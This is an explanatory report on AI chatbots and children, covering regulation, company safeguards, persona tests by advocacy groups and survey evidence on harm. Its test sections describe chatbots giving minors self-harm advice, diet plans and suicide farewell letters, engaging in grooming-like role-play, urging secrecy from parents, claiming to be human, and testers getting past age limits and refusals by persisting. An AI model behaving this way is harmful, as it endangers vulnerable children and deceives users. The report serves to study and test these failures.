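# Child safety and harmful content in AI chatbots: what regulators demand and how companies respond

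## Which chatbots do children use, and what content is at issue?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Children use chatbots for homework, entertainment, advice and company. Some chatbots have had sexual conversations with users under 18, or have given them content that promotes eating disorders, self-harm, drug use or violence. Regulators in several countries have responded with new laws, lawsuits and questions that companies must answer. Companies have introduced age checks, teen versions, parental controls and bans on younger users.

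### Four kinds of chatbot

Most children who use a chatbot use an AI assistant, a general-purpose program made for questions and tasks. In a 2026 survey of children aged 10 to 17 by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). The best-known assistant is ChatGPT. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13, or higher where a country's law requires it, and tells users under 18 to get a parent's permission (*Terms of Use*, 2026). Its help page *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* warns that some output may not suit all ages and advises caution even with children old enough to have an account.

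An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. It remembers details from earlier chats and can seem caring or intimate, which is much of its appeal. One example is Replika, where each user talks to a personal avatar. Replika's minimum age is 18, according to the company's *How do I update my birthday or age*.

Some companion services let users create the characters. On Character.AI, the most widely used of these among Australian children, anyone can invent a character, give it a voice and publish it for others to talk to. Many characters imitate celebrities or figures from films and games. The company therefore does not write most of what defines its product. eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide for parents, lists a minimum age of 13, while Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, lists 16. Since 25 November 2025, however, the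 company has allowed users under 18 to make videos and stories with characters but not to hold open-ended chats with them, which is the service's main feature. Chai, another companion service, sets its minimum age at 18. eSafety's *Chai AI* describes it as uncensored and warns that sexual or violent themes can appear without a prompt from the user.

The last kind is built into an app that a child already has, such as Meta AI, the chatbot in Instagram and Meta's other apps. Instagram's general minimum age is 13, and a teenager there doesn't have to look for a chatbot, install one or tell a parent about it. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers can talk to Meta AI but not to the user-made characters that Meta offers adults. The types can overlap, as they do in Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. It answers questions as an assistant does, but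 a review by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, *My AI*, found that it presents itself as a virtual friend and talks like one. Children also bring worries about their health, feelings and friendships to ordinary assistants, so a rule that covers only products sold as companions misses many important conversations.

Some children use chatbots despite being under the minimum age in the company's terms. In eSafety's survey, 2% of the children had used a companion app intended only for adults.

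### How a chatbot makes a reply

Every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers have trained on a vast amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. They then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples so that it answers questions, stays in character or refuses certain requests. When a child sends a message, the model also receives the earlier part of the conversation and the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the operator that set the chatbot's role, tone and limits. The model composes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Many operators also filter messages with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual content. One may check what the child wrote before the model receives it, and another may check the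 reply before it appears on the screen. Chai told eSafety that it passes a flagged message to a separate model trained to answer that the text is inappropriate.

The company that runs a chatbot often did not build the underlying model. When eSafety questioned four companion services in mid-2025, one of them, Chub AI, reported using only models that members of an online community had adapted and shared. About two thirds of the models behind another, Nomi, were unmodified commercial models. In its *Under 18 API Guidance*, OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to add their own safeguards when they serve minors. A harmful reply can therefore have causes at two or three companies. eSafety considers the operator responsible for filtering inputs and outputs, whoever trained the model.

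### The content at issue

The law sorts content into roughly three categories: illegal for everyone, lawful for adults but off limits to minors, and lawful for everyone but potentially harmful. Which category a chatbot's reply falls into depends on the country. eSafety's definitions are among the more useful ones because the regulator wrote them for its questions to chatbot companies. For Britain, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) lists examples of illegal content that chatbots can produce.

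| Kind of content | What it covers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversation | Explicit chat; romantic or sexual role-play | Explicit chat is generally lawful for adults, and Australia restricts it for minors. Material that sexualises a child is illegal for everyone in Australia, text included. Romantic role-play that is not explicit is mostly lawful but harmful. |
| Content that normalises eating disorders | Replies that present disordered eating as normal or admirable, or that coach it | Lawful for adults, restricted for minors in Australia and Britain. |
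| Encouragement of self-harm | Replies that encourage, promote or give instruction in suicide or self-injury | Illegal for everyone in Britain when it encourages the act. Australia restricts it for minors. |
| Drug promotion | Replies that make drug use attractive or help a minor plan it | Offering to supply illegal drugs is a crime. Praise of drug use is mostly lawful but harmful. |
| Encouragement of violence | Replies that urge or approve of hurting someone | Inciting a specific attack is a crime in most countries. Australia restricts high-impact violent material for minors. |

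Under Australian law, eSafety's definition of self-harm material includes anything that encourages, promotes or gives instruction in suicide, deliberate self-injury or an eating disorder. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from listed kinds of material, including eating disorder content and content that encourages people to take harmful substances. The United States has no comparable national list. Its constitution protects much speech that other countries restrict, including praise of drugs or violence, although states may limit minors' access to sexual material. American authorities have therefore relied heavily on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

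Companies draw up their own lists of harmful content, which overlap with the legal ones. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders, among other things.

Whether a conversation belongs in any of these categories depends on whether the chatbot's reply encourages the behaviour, not on the subject alone. Regulators do not object to a chatbot that explains what anorexia is, gives a helpline number or discusses a violent novel for a school essay. A character's profile can also mislead. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, the journalist Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls finding characters whose profiles advertised skill in suicide prevention but who drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide.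 One of them discouraged the tester from contacting a crisis line. A filter that looked only for worrying topics, or relied on the profile, would have had trouble telling these characters from helpful ones.

### Why conversations are harder to oversee than pages or feeds

A web page exists before anyone opens it, and visitors see much the same text. Search engines can find it, and regulators can read it, keep a copy and demand its removal. Social media software picks which posts each user sees, but the posts are still fixed items that somebody published and that other people can see and report.

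A chatbot generates each reply when the child sends a message, based on that message and the earlier conversation. A teenager who mentions being unhappy with their weight gets an answer about their own weight. They can then object, ask for more or change the story, and the next answer shifts accordingly. A long conversation may lead to content that no single question would have produced.

The way a chatbot talks to children matters as well as what it says. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that companies generally design chatbots to talk like a friend or confidant, and that this may lead children in particular to trust them and form relationships with them. A child who sees a chatbot as a confidant may keep its replies from a parent.

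As DCMS points out, chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours at a time. Parents could read the transcripts, but few will get through that much text, even if the child hands over the phone. Companies have begun to offer summaries instead. Meta shows parents the topics that a teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, up to ten at a time, but not the questions or answers. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company brought similar supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Showing only topics leaves teenagers some privacy, but a worried parent can't tell from a topic whether the chatbot's answer was helpful or dangerous.

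Regulators also struggle to detect harmful chatbot replies with the methods used for other online content. Much of the policing of images online relies on comparing uploads with databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. A newly generated reply has no match in these databases. Social media moderation also relies on reports from other users, which are scarce when the conversation has no other users in it. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI received 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide that it confirmed as breaches of its rules, Chai received 28 and Nomi two. These services differ greatly in size, and the counts reflect users' readiness to complain as much as the amount of harmful content, so a low count does not show that a service has little of it. The remaining methods are slower. Researchers can pose as minors and record the replies,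 regulators can compel companies to disclose what they know, and families sometimes find the chat logs after something has gone wrong.

### The regulators

The FTC enforces US federal consumer protection law and can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of an offence. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies on the state's behalf. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI's user data, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

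Australia's eSafety Commissioner can issue legally binding demands for answers, called information notices, and can ask a court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million for each breach of the country's online safety codes and standards. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, the Online Safety Act does not yet cover a standalone chatbot that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its output. Because of this gap, when Ofcom investigated the social network X in 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

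In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act and shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities. Each country's data protection authority enforces privacy law.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- 19 April 2023: Snap opens My AI to all Snapchat users, as Fortune (2023) reports.
- October 2024: Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, in what Harrison Dupré calls the first suit of its kind.
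- September 2025: The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on minors.
- 29 October 2025: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for users under 18, according to Fortune (2025).
- 1 January 2026: California's law on companion chatbots, known as SB 243, takes effect.
- 9 March 2026: The last of Australia's codes on age-restricted material come into force, and eSafety begins to enforce them against chatbots.
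- 19 August 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out ChatGPT for Teens, as Koh reports.
- 12 October 2026: Character.AI's owner files for bankruptcy, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: The company names a buyer for the platform, subject to court approval, and excludes minors' accounts from the sale, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).
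- 8 December 2026: The British government opens a consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, as DCMS announces.

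## What do chatbots say to test accounts posing as minors?

Most public knowledge of what chatbots tell minors comes from persona tests, in which researchers pose as an invented child, talk to a chatbot and record its replies. Campaign groups have published the best-known tests, but companies use the method too. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to put risky questions to ChatGPT, Character.AI and Google's Gemini.

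### How a persona test works

The researchers first invent the children they will pose as. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful online content, created three fictional 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT: a girl with depression and suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Its report *Fake Friend* (2025) describes the test in full. ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group for families, invented five children aged 12 to 15 to test Character.AI. Its report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) explains that the group and its partner, Heat Initiative, drew on recorded conversations, profiles of real children and advice from parents and safety experts.

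The researchers then open an account with the child's age, because many operators apply stricter rules to users under 18. On Character.AI, the testers also mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. They registered the 12-year-old's account with an age of 13, the youngest Character.AI accepted.

CCDH wrote a fixed list of 20 prompts for each child, based on earlier research and on forums where people discuss self-harm. Other researchers can use the list to repeat the test or to test a newer model. ParentsTogether Action held open conversations instead, which are closer to the way teenagers use companion chatbots but harder to compare. It chose ten characters to suit each child, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions, and talked to each character for 15 minutes. It then dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and had longer conversations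 with the remaining 26.

CCDH labelled a reply harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. ParentsTogether Action counted each reply with harmful content as one instance, regardless of its length. It sorted the instances into five categories with help from Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan.

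At the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, staff and child-safety experts hold conversations with chatbots, often repeating a prompt to see how much the answers vary. The Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets pass marks, currently requiring a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, such as a teenager's plain statement that they intend to hurt themselves. The most serious categories of harm, which the Institute calls Red Lines, cover suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs.

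### Dangerous advice from ChatGPT

CCDH first tested ChatGPT in the ordinary app, where researchers posed as each child for up to two hours. They worked through the list, took up ChatGPT's suggested follow-up questions and tried again when it refused. Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT had given the girl with depression advice about self-injury and the boy a plan for getting drunk. It gave the second girl a dangerously restrictive diet plan after 20 minutes, and wrote farewell letters to family and friends for the girl with depression after 72 minutes. In all, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer.

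Associated Press reporters read more than three hours of these conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). They found that ChatGPT usually warned against the risky behaviour but then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. This finding matters because it did not depend on CCDH's labels.

For the second part, the researchers used OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to a model. They sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in the app. CCDH judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. Almost half of the harmful replies also suggested ways to continue the conversation, sometimes by offering more similar material.

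### What 53% means

Newspapers reported that more than half of ChatGPT's answers were dangerous. The percentage is correct, but the 1,200 answers came from only 60 questions, each asked 20 times. Repeating a question shows how consistently ChatGPT handles it, but provides almost no evidence of how ChatGPT would handle other questions a teenager might ask.

CCDH sent each of 60 prompts to ChatGPT 20 times through the API. According to its methodology, 24 of the prompts never produced a harmful reply. The other 36 produced 638 harmful replies out of 720, a rate of 89%. The overall rate of about half therefore combines some questions that ChatGPT answered harmfully on nearly every attempt with others that it never answered harmfully.

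The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which prompts CCDH chose. Replacing ten of the 36 prompts with ten that ChatGPT handled safely would have lowered it to about 38%. The margin of error would be about three percentage points either way if all 1,200 replies were independent, but with 60 prompts it is about 12 points, which gives a range from roughly 41% to 65%. Even that range assumes that CCDH drew its prompts at random from a larger set, whereas it chose them for their connection with known dangers.

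The finding that still holds is worse for OpenAI. GPT-4o's safeguards failed at least once in 20 attempts on each of 36 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and they usually failed in most of the attempts.

### Repeats on newer models

CCDH repeated the exercise in late August 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, and published the results in October. The group sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that CCDH blamed a change in training. GPT-5 was trained to give a safe but still useful answer where GPT-4o would more often have refused outright. A gap of 11 answers in 120 could be due to chance, so the test does not establish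 that GPT-5 was worse, but it gives parents no reason to think it was safer.

In October 2026 the group, by then called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again, this time only in the app. This test was better designed than the 2025 one. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers opened four free accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They asked 30 questions from each account, each in a new conversation. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

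The researchers returned to the 71 safe answers and pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 more minutes on each. By the end, 98 of the 120 conversations (82%) had produced a harmful answer. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted its unfinished conversations as safe. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT again wrote a farewell letter for a supposed 13-year-old, as it had in 2025.

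The fall from 53% to 41% may reflect some improvement, but the two tests differed too much to confirm it. The second used 30 questions instead of 60, and accounts with a declared age instead of the API. In October 2026, two in five direct questions from a declared 13-year-old still got a harmful answer on the first attempt. The 82% figure measures how often the safeguards failed when a user persisted.

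### Sexual conversation on Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action's testers recorded 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours on Character.AI, or one every four or five minutes. The group sorted them as follows:

| Category | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
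| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

All the grooming involved a child persona and a character presented as an adult. Some characters praised the child excessively, described the relationship as special and told the child to hide it from their parents. The testers counted it as emotional manipulation when characters insisted they were human or complained of being abandoned while the child was away. One character told a child persona to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication. Another, modelled on a well-known sportsman, offered cannabis to a 15-year-old persona.

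The total does not give a failure rate, because the group counted harmful replies without comparing them with the number of harmless ones. A single long conversation can also add dozens of harmful replies to the total. The choice of characters increased the count too, because the testers spent most of their time with the 26 that had been inventive in the first 15 minutes. In some conversations, the testers raised sensitive subjects themselves, but in others the character did. The testers also picked popular characters of kinds that children like. The service had two statements of the child's age, so it could hardly have mistaken these users for adults.

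Character.AI told the *Washington Post* that users had created two of the celebrity characters in the test and that it had removed them. The service had about 18 million characters at the time, so the removal affected only a tiny fraction of them. The company later decided to end open-ended chat for minors, so the test results apply to the service as it was in 2025.

Other companion services performed no better in a review by Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm, a mental health lab at the university. The findings in Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* include harmful sexual role-play and suggestions that users hurt themselves or others. The testers also easily got past the services' age limits and Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers.

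### Crisis support and the risk ratings

The largest recent test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, covers ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers in August 2026. It used more than 4,000 prompts, sent from the same kinds of teenage accounts in both rounds. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it fell below the 95% mark on three of the five Red Lines. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered necessary.

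The test also measured how often ChatGPT directed users to help. A chatbot can avoid giving dangerous instructions and still fail a suicidal teenager by not referring them to anyone who can help. Fowler (2026) reports the results for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Clinical reviewers marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource, and ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. It referred the user to a medical or mental health professional in 68% of replies before the launch and 58% afterwards, though it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch.

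The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment because its team had already completed a full round of tests when OpenAI announced the new version. Having a baseline is a strength, and few other tests have one. But the comparison has no control group and OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, so another update during those weeks could explain part of the drop.

The Institute gives each product an overall rating on a five-step scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. It rates ChatGPT unacceptable, one step worse than its earlier rating of ChatGPT 5. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Meta AI as unacceptable and Gemini as high risk, in both the version for children under 13 and the one with protections for teenagers. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* also lists Grok as unacceptable and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as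 moderate.

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The Institute scores each product on eight principles, including fairness and the handling of personal data, but does not average the scores. A severe harm that occurs often enough determines the rating on its own. A parent can reasonably use the result as a warning, but two products rated "unacceptable" may not fail equally often or in the same way.

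### Results by kind of content

Each chatbot in these tests was safe on some topics and unsafe on others. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play but handled crises badly in the same round of tests. An operator's good results on sexual content are therefore weak evidence of how its chatbot handles eating disorders.

| Kind of content | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Sexual conversation | ChatGPT refused explicit role-play in 2026 (Youth AI Safety Institute). On Character.AI it was the most common kind of harm in 2025 (ParentsTogether Action). |
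| Eating disorders | ChatGPT gave harmful replies 66% of the time in 2025 (CCDH) and in half of first answers in October 2026 (Brinsa). |
| Suicide and self-harm | ChatGPT gave harmful replies 44% of the time in 2025 (CCDH) and named a hotline in 23% of the replies that called for a crisis resource in 2026 (Fowler). |
| Drugs and alcohol | ChatGPT gave harmful replies 50% of the time in 2025 (CCDH). |
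| Violence | Characters on Character.AI suggested or threatened violence in 2025 (ParentsTogether Action). |

Eating disorders had the highest share of harmful replies in 2025. In 2026, half of the first answers on the subject were harmful, compared with roughly a third on the other two subjects together. One likely reason is that many of these requests resemble ordinary questions about dieting. Sexual role-play is easier to recognise, but assistants have not always refused it. CCDH cites a report that Gemini engaged in sexual chat with an account registered to a 13-year-old.

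CCDH and CNN separately tested ten chatbots with users who seemed to be planning violent attacks. Most gave at least some help, and nearly all failed to discourage the user. Only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence. Several of the companies said they had made changes since the test.

### Objections to the method

Every prompt on CCDH's list concerns self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and most teenagers will never ask most of them. Critics can fairly say that the testers are trying to get harmful answers, but safeguards exist for just these questions. The criticism is stronger for the follow-up rounds, where an adult with a plan keeps pushing for 20 minutes, but weak for the 49 harmful first answers of October 2026, which the chatbots gave without any pressure.

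Testing through the API raises a different problem, because it can miss all the hidden instructions, classifiers, crisis messages and age settings that an operator usually adds to its model. Torney warns in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that such a test may score a version of the product that no teenager has ever used. CCDH's 1,200 replies have this weakness, since API requests include no date of birth and hardly any of the prompts mention an age. The 53% therefore describes what GPT-4o told almost anyone who asked, not how ChatGPT treated users registered as 13.

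Despite the app's extra safeguards, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer there, compared with 36 through the API. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make ChatGPT more compliant. A simpler explanation is that CCDH's researchers pushed back against refusals in the app but not through the API. Either way, the API figures do not seem to overstate what a determined user could get from the app.

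The scoring is harder to defend, because CCDH and ParentsTogether Action campaign for stricter rules and their own researchers decided which replies were harmful. CCDH's test of whether an answer "could result in injury or unsafe behavior" is also broader than the legal definitions, which generally cover encouragement, promotion or instruction. A factual answer with a clear warning can therefore count the same as a detailed plan. CCDH's prompts include both requests for help in hiding eating habits from family and questions a curious pupil might ask, such as whether steroids make people taller. CCDH published its prompts and many of the replies, and ParentsTogether Action published its full transcripts, so sceptics can check the labels. Scores from a panel of outside clinicians who did not know which product had produced each reply would be more convincing.

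The Youth AI Safety Institute has clinical reviewers but a different conflict of interest. It evaluates products made by some of its funders, which include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. It says it keeps full control over its findings. Companies may comment on factual points before publication but cannot approve or edit the work. ChatGPT received the worst rating on the scale despite OpenAI's support.

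OpenAI has disputed the results. It told the Associated Press that much of the Institute's testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active on the new accounts, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler replies that the company disclosed the delay, which lasts several hours, only after the tests, and that failures also occurred well after that period. The delay mainly affects alerts to parents. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT left out a hotline when it answered a teenager in crisis, especially since the Institute had confirmed that the accounts were using the teen version. CCDH's researchers waited at least a day after linking each account to a parent's before testing it.

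In response to CCDH, OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the group's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That objection is a good reason not to conclude from CCDH's work that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals, but it doesn't address the content of ChatGPT's replies.

Benchmarks could make it easier to compare companies. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a set way of scoring the answers, so a computer can often run the whole test. The Institute uses some alongside its own conversations, but it cautions that a company can raise its score without removing the danger. Torney admits that nobody has yet settled how to choose the standard, how closely an invented teenager resembles a real one, or whether a scorer's idea of harm matches what hurts children. A full assessment by hand can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time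 the results appear. The Institute has begun to work on these questions with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center.

Even a perfect persona test wouldn't show how often real children receive harmful answers, because it measures how likely a chatbot is to give one after a child asks a dangerous question, not how many children ask. If, for illustration, one teenage conversation in 1,000 contained a question like CCDH's and 41% of the first answers were harmful, harmful answers would be rare for any one teenager, but there would be about 400 in every million conversations. The true rate could be far higher or lower, and only the companies have the chat records needed to calculate it.

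## What is known about harm to real children?

Persona tests record what chatbots tell invented children. Most research on real children relies on surveys of the children themselves. These surveys show fairly reliably how many minors use chatbots, but only roughly how many encounter harmful content. They can't show how many minors have been harmed by a chatbot, and the few studies that have looked for such an effect have conflicting results.

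### How many minors use chatbots, and what for?

eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of the 79% who had used an assistant or companion, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes. A third of users had asked what to do in a situation, and a third had asked about their physical health. Smaller groups had talked about their feelings or challenges (22%) or asked for advice about their mental health (20%).

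Children often raise these subjects with ordinary assistants. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), eSafety's full report on the survey, found that 46% of assistant users had asked an assistant for personal advice, while 28% of companion users had asked a companion. Children used companions more often for company, and 43% of companion users had role-played, flirted or chatted about interests with one. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion.

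Estimates of how many children confide in AI range from about a tenth to a third, largely because researchers ask different questions. The main recent surveys outside Australia are the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The table gives every figure as a share of all children surveyed, which meant converting two from shares of users.

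| Survey | Children | Ever used | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10 to 17 | 79% (assistant or companion) | 17% chatted about feelings or challenges |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13 to 17 | 64% (chatbot) | 12% got emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9 to 17 | 67% (chatbot) | 32% discussed feelings or personal problems |
| Ofcom | UK, 8 to 17 | 56% (any AI) | 11% used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend |

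Pew's figures have a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, but they date from autumn 2025 and use is growing. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. That share had risen by almost half in a year, and most of those who had asked had told nobody. Australia's survey used a panel of volunteers, so its results may represent the whole population less well than its quotas for age, sex and region suggest.

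Newspapers often quote a much higher number, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers. The survey counted ChatGPT or Claude as a companion when a teenager used it as one, for instance to chat about their day. eSafety counted only products marketed as companions, and got 8%. Both numbers can be right, but the lower one is a better guide for a law that covers companion products, while the higher one is closer to the number of teenagers who have ever had a personal chat with any AI. Even in Robb and Mann's survey, only 33% of teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships.

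### How many meet harmful content?

In the Australian survey, 20% of users reported at least one potentially harmful interaction. That total includes the 8% who said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. Some users reported content closer to what regulators worry about. Among all users, 4% said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, which amounts to about 80,000 Australian children if the sample is representative. Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had chatted about kissing or sex, though the researchers don't know how many had asked for this content.

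A survey of 3,466 US adolescents by Hinduja and Patchin found far higher figures. According to a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

The gap between 4% and 14.7% is much too wide to be sampling error. Encouragement to self-harm is also narrower and more serious than a suggestion that something bad for the body is okay, so it should be rarer, yet it has the higher figure. Some teenagers answer online surveys carelessly or as a joke, which inflates the count of any rare experience. eSafety's figure may be too low because it recruited children through their parents, and a child who expects a parent to see the answers may not report such an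 experience. Neither figure is reliable enough to quote alone.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not okay or not meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

Real conversations would be better evidence than memories of them, but outsiders see very few. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying them directly. It sorted by topic what 3,363 young Americans had typed into AI apps, using data from Aura, a company that sells parental monitoring software and employs several of the researchers. The families had all chosen to install the software and a special keyboard that records typing, so they may be more worried, or have more reason to worry, than most. The keyboard captures only the child's side, so the data can show that a child began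 a romantic or sexual role-play, but not whether the chatbot refused, played along or made it more explicit.

Company statistics can understate how many people are affected when they count messages rather than users. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the average user sent 50 messages a week and each person in trouble sent one such message, that would be 0.5% of users. The estimate also leaves out self-harm and eating disorders, and it isn't specific to minors.

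Researchers have also examined 35,000 conversations with Replika, a companion app for adults. According to a summary by Nagata and colleagues, the conversations included emotional manipulation, verbal abuse and replies that made self-harm seem normal. Real users therefore do receive the kinds of replies that persona tests provoke, but it is not known how many minors receive them.

### Does chatbot use damage mental health?

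Most studies of this question are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured chatbot use and mental health at a single point in time. In one of the largest, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults and found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of other people had that level of depression, about 25% of daily users would. The link was stronger in younger adults.

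Why people use a chatbot seems to matter more than how much they use it. Nagata and colleagues review studies of students and young adults in which those who turned to AI for company or emotional support were more depressed than others. Those who used it for learning were not, and in one study they were less depressed and less lonely.

Longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once, can show which change came first. In one study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. Distressed teenagers turned to AI to escape or to find company. This is the best evidence yet that distress leads adolescents to use AI heavily, rather than the reverse. However, the study was published in 2024, so its data predate the chatbots that teenagers use now, and it measured dependence on AI in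 general, not relationships with AI companions.

A newer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), suggests the opposite. It followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. People who kept up their use had less contact with other people, which predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey also took the second. The result would look worse than the truth if people who were doing well left both the app and the study, or better if the most troubled dropped out. The study sampled Character.AI users rather than teenagers.

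The clearest way to separate cause from effect is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned one group to talk to Replika and another to play word games over three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

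That result counts against the idea that using a companion for a few weeks harms the average user. But a trial with about 90 people in each group would probably miss an average effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which many psychologists would call small to moderate, and it has almost no chance of detecting a rare but catastrophic harm. Replika is also closed to minors, and the participants had not turned to a companion during a crisis.

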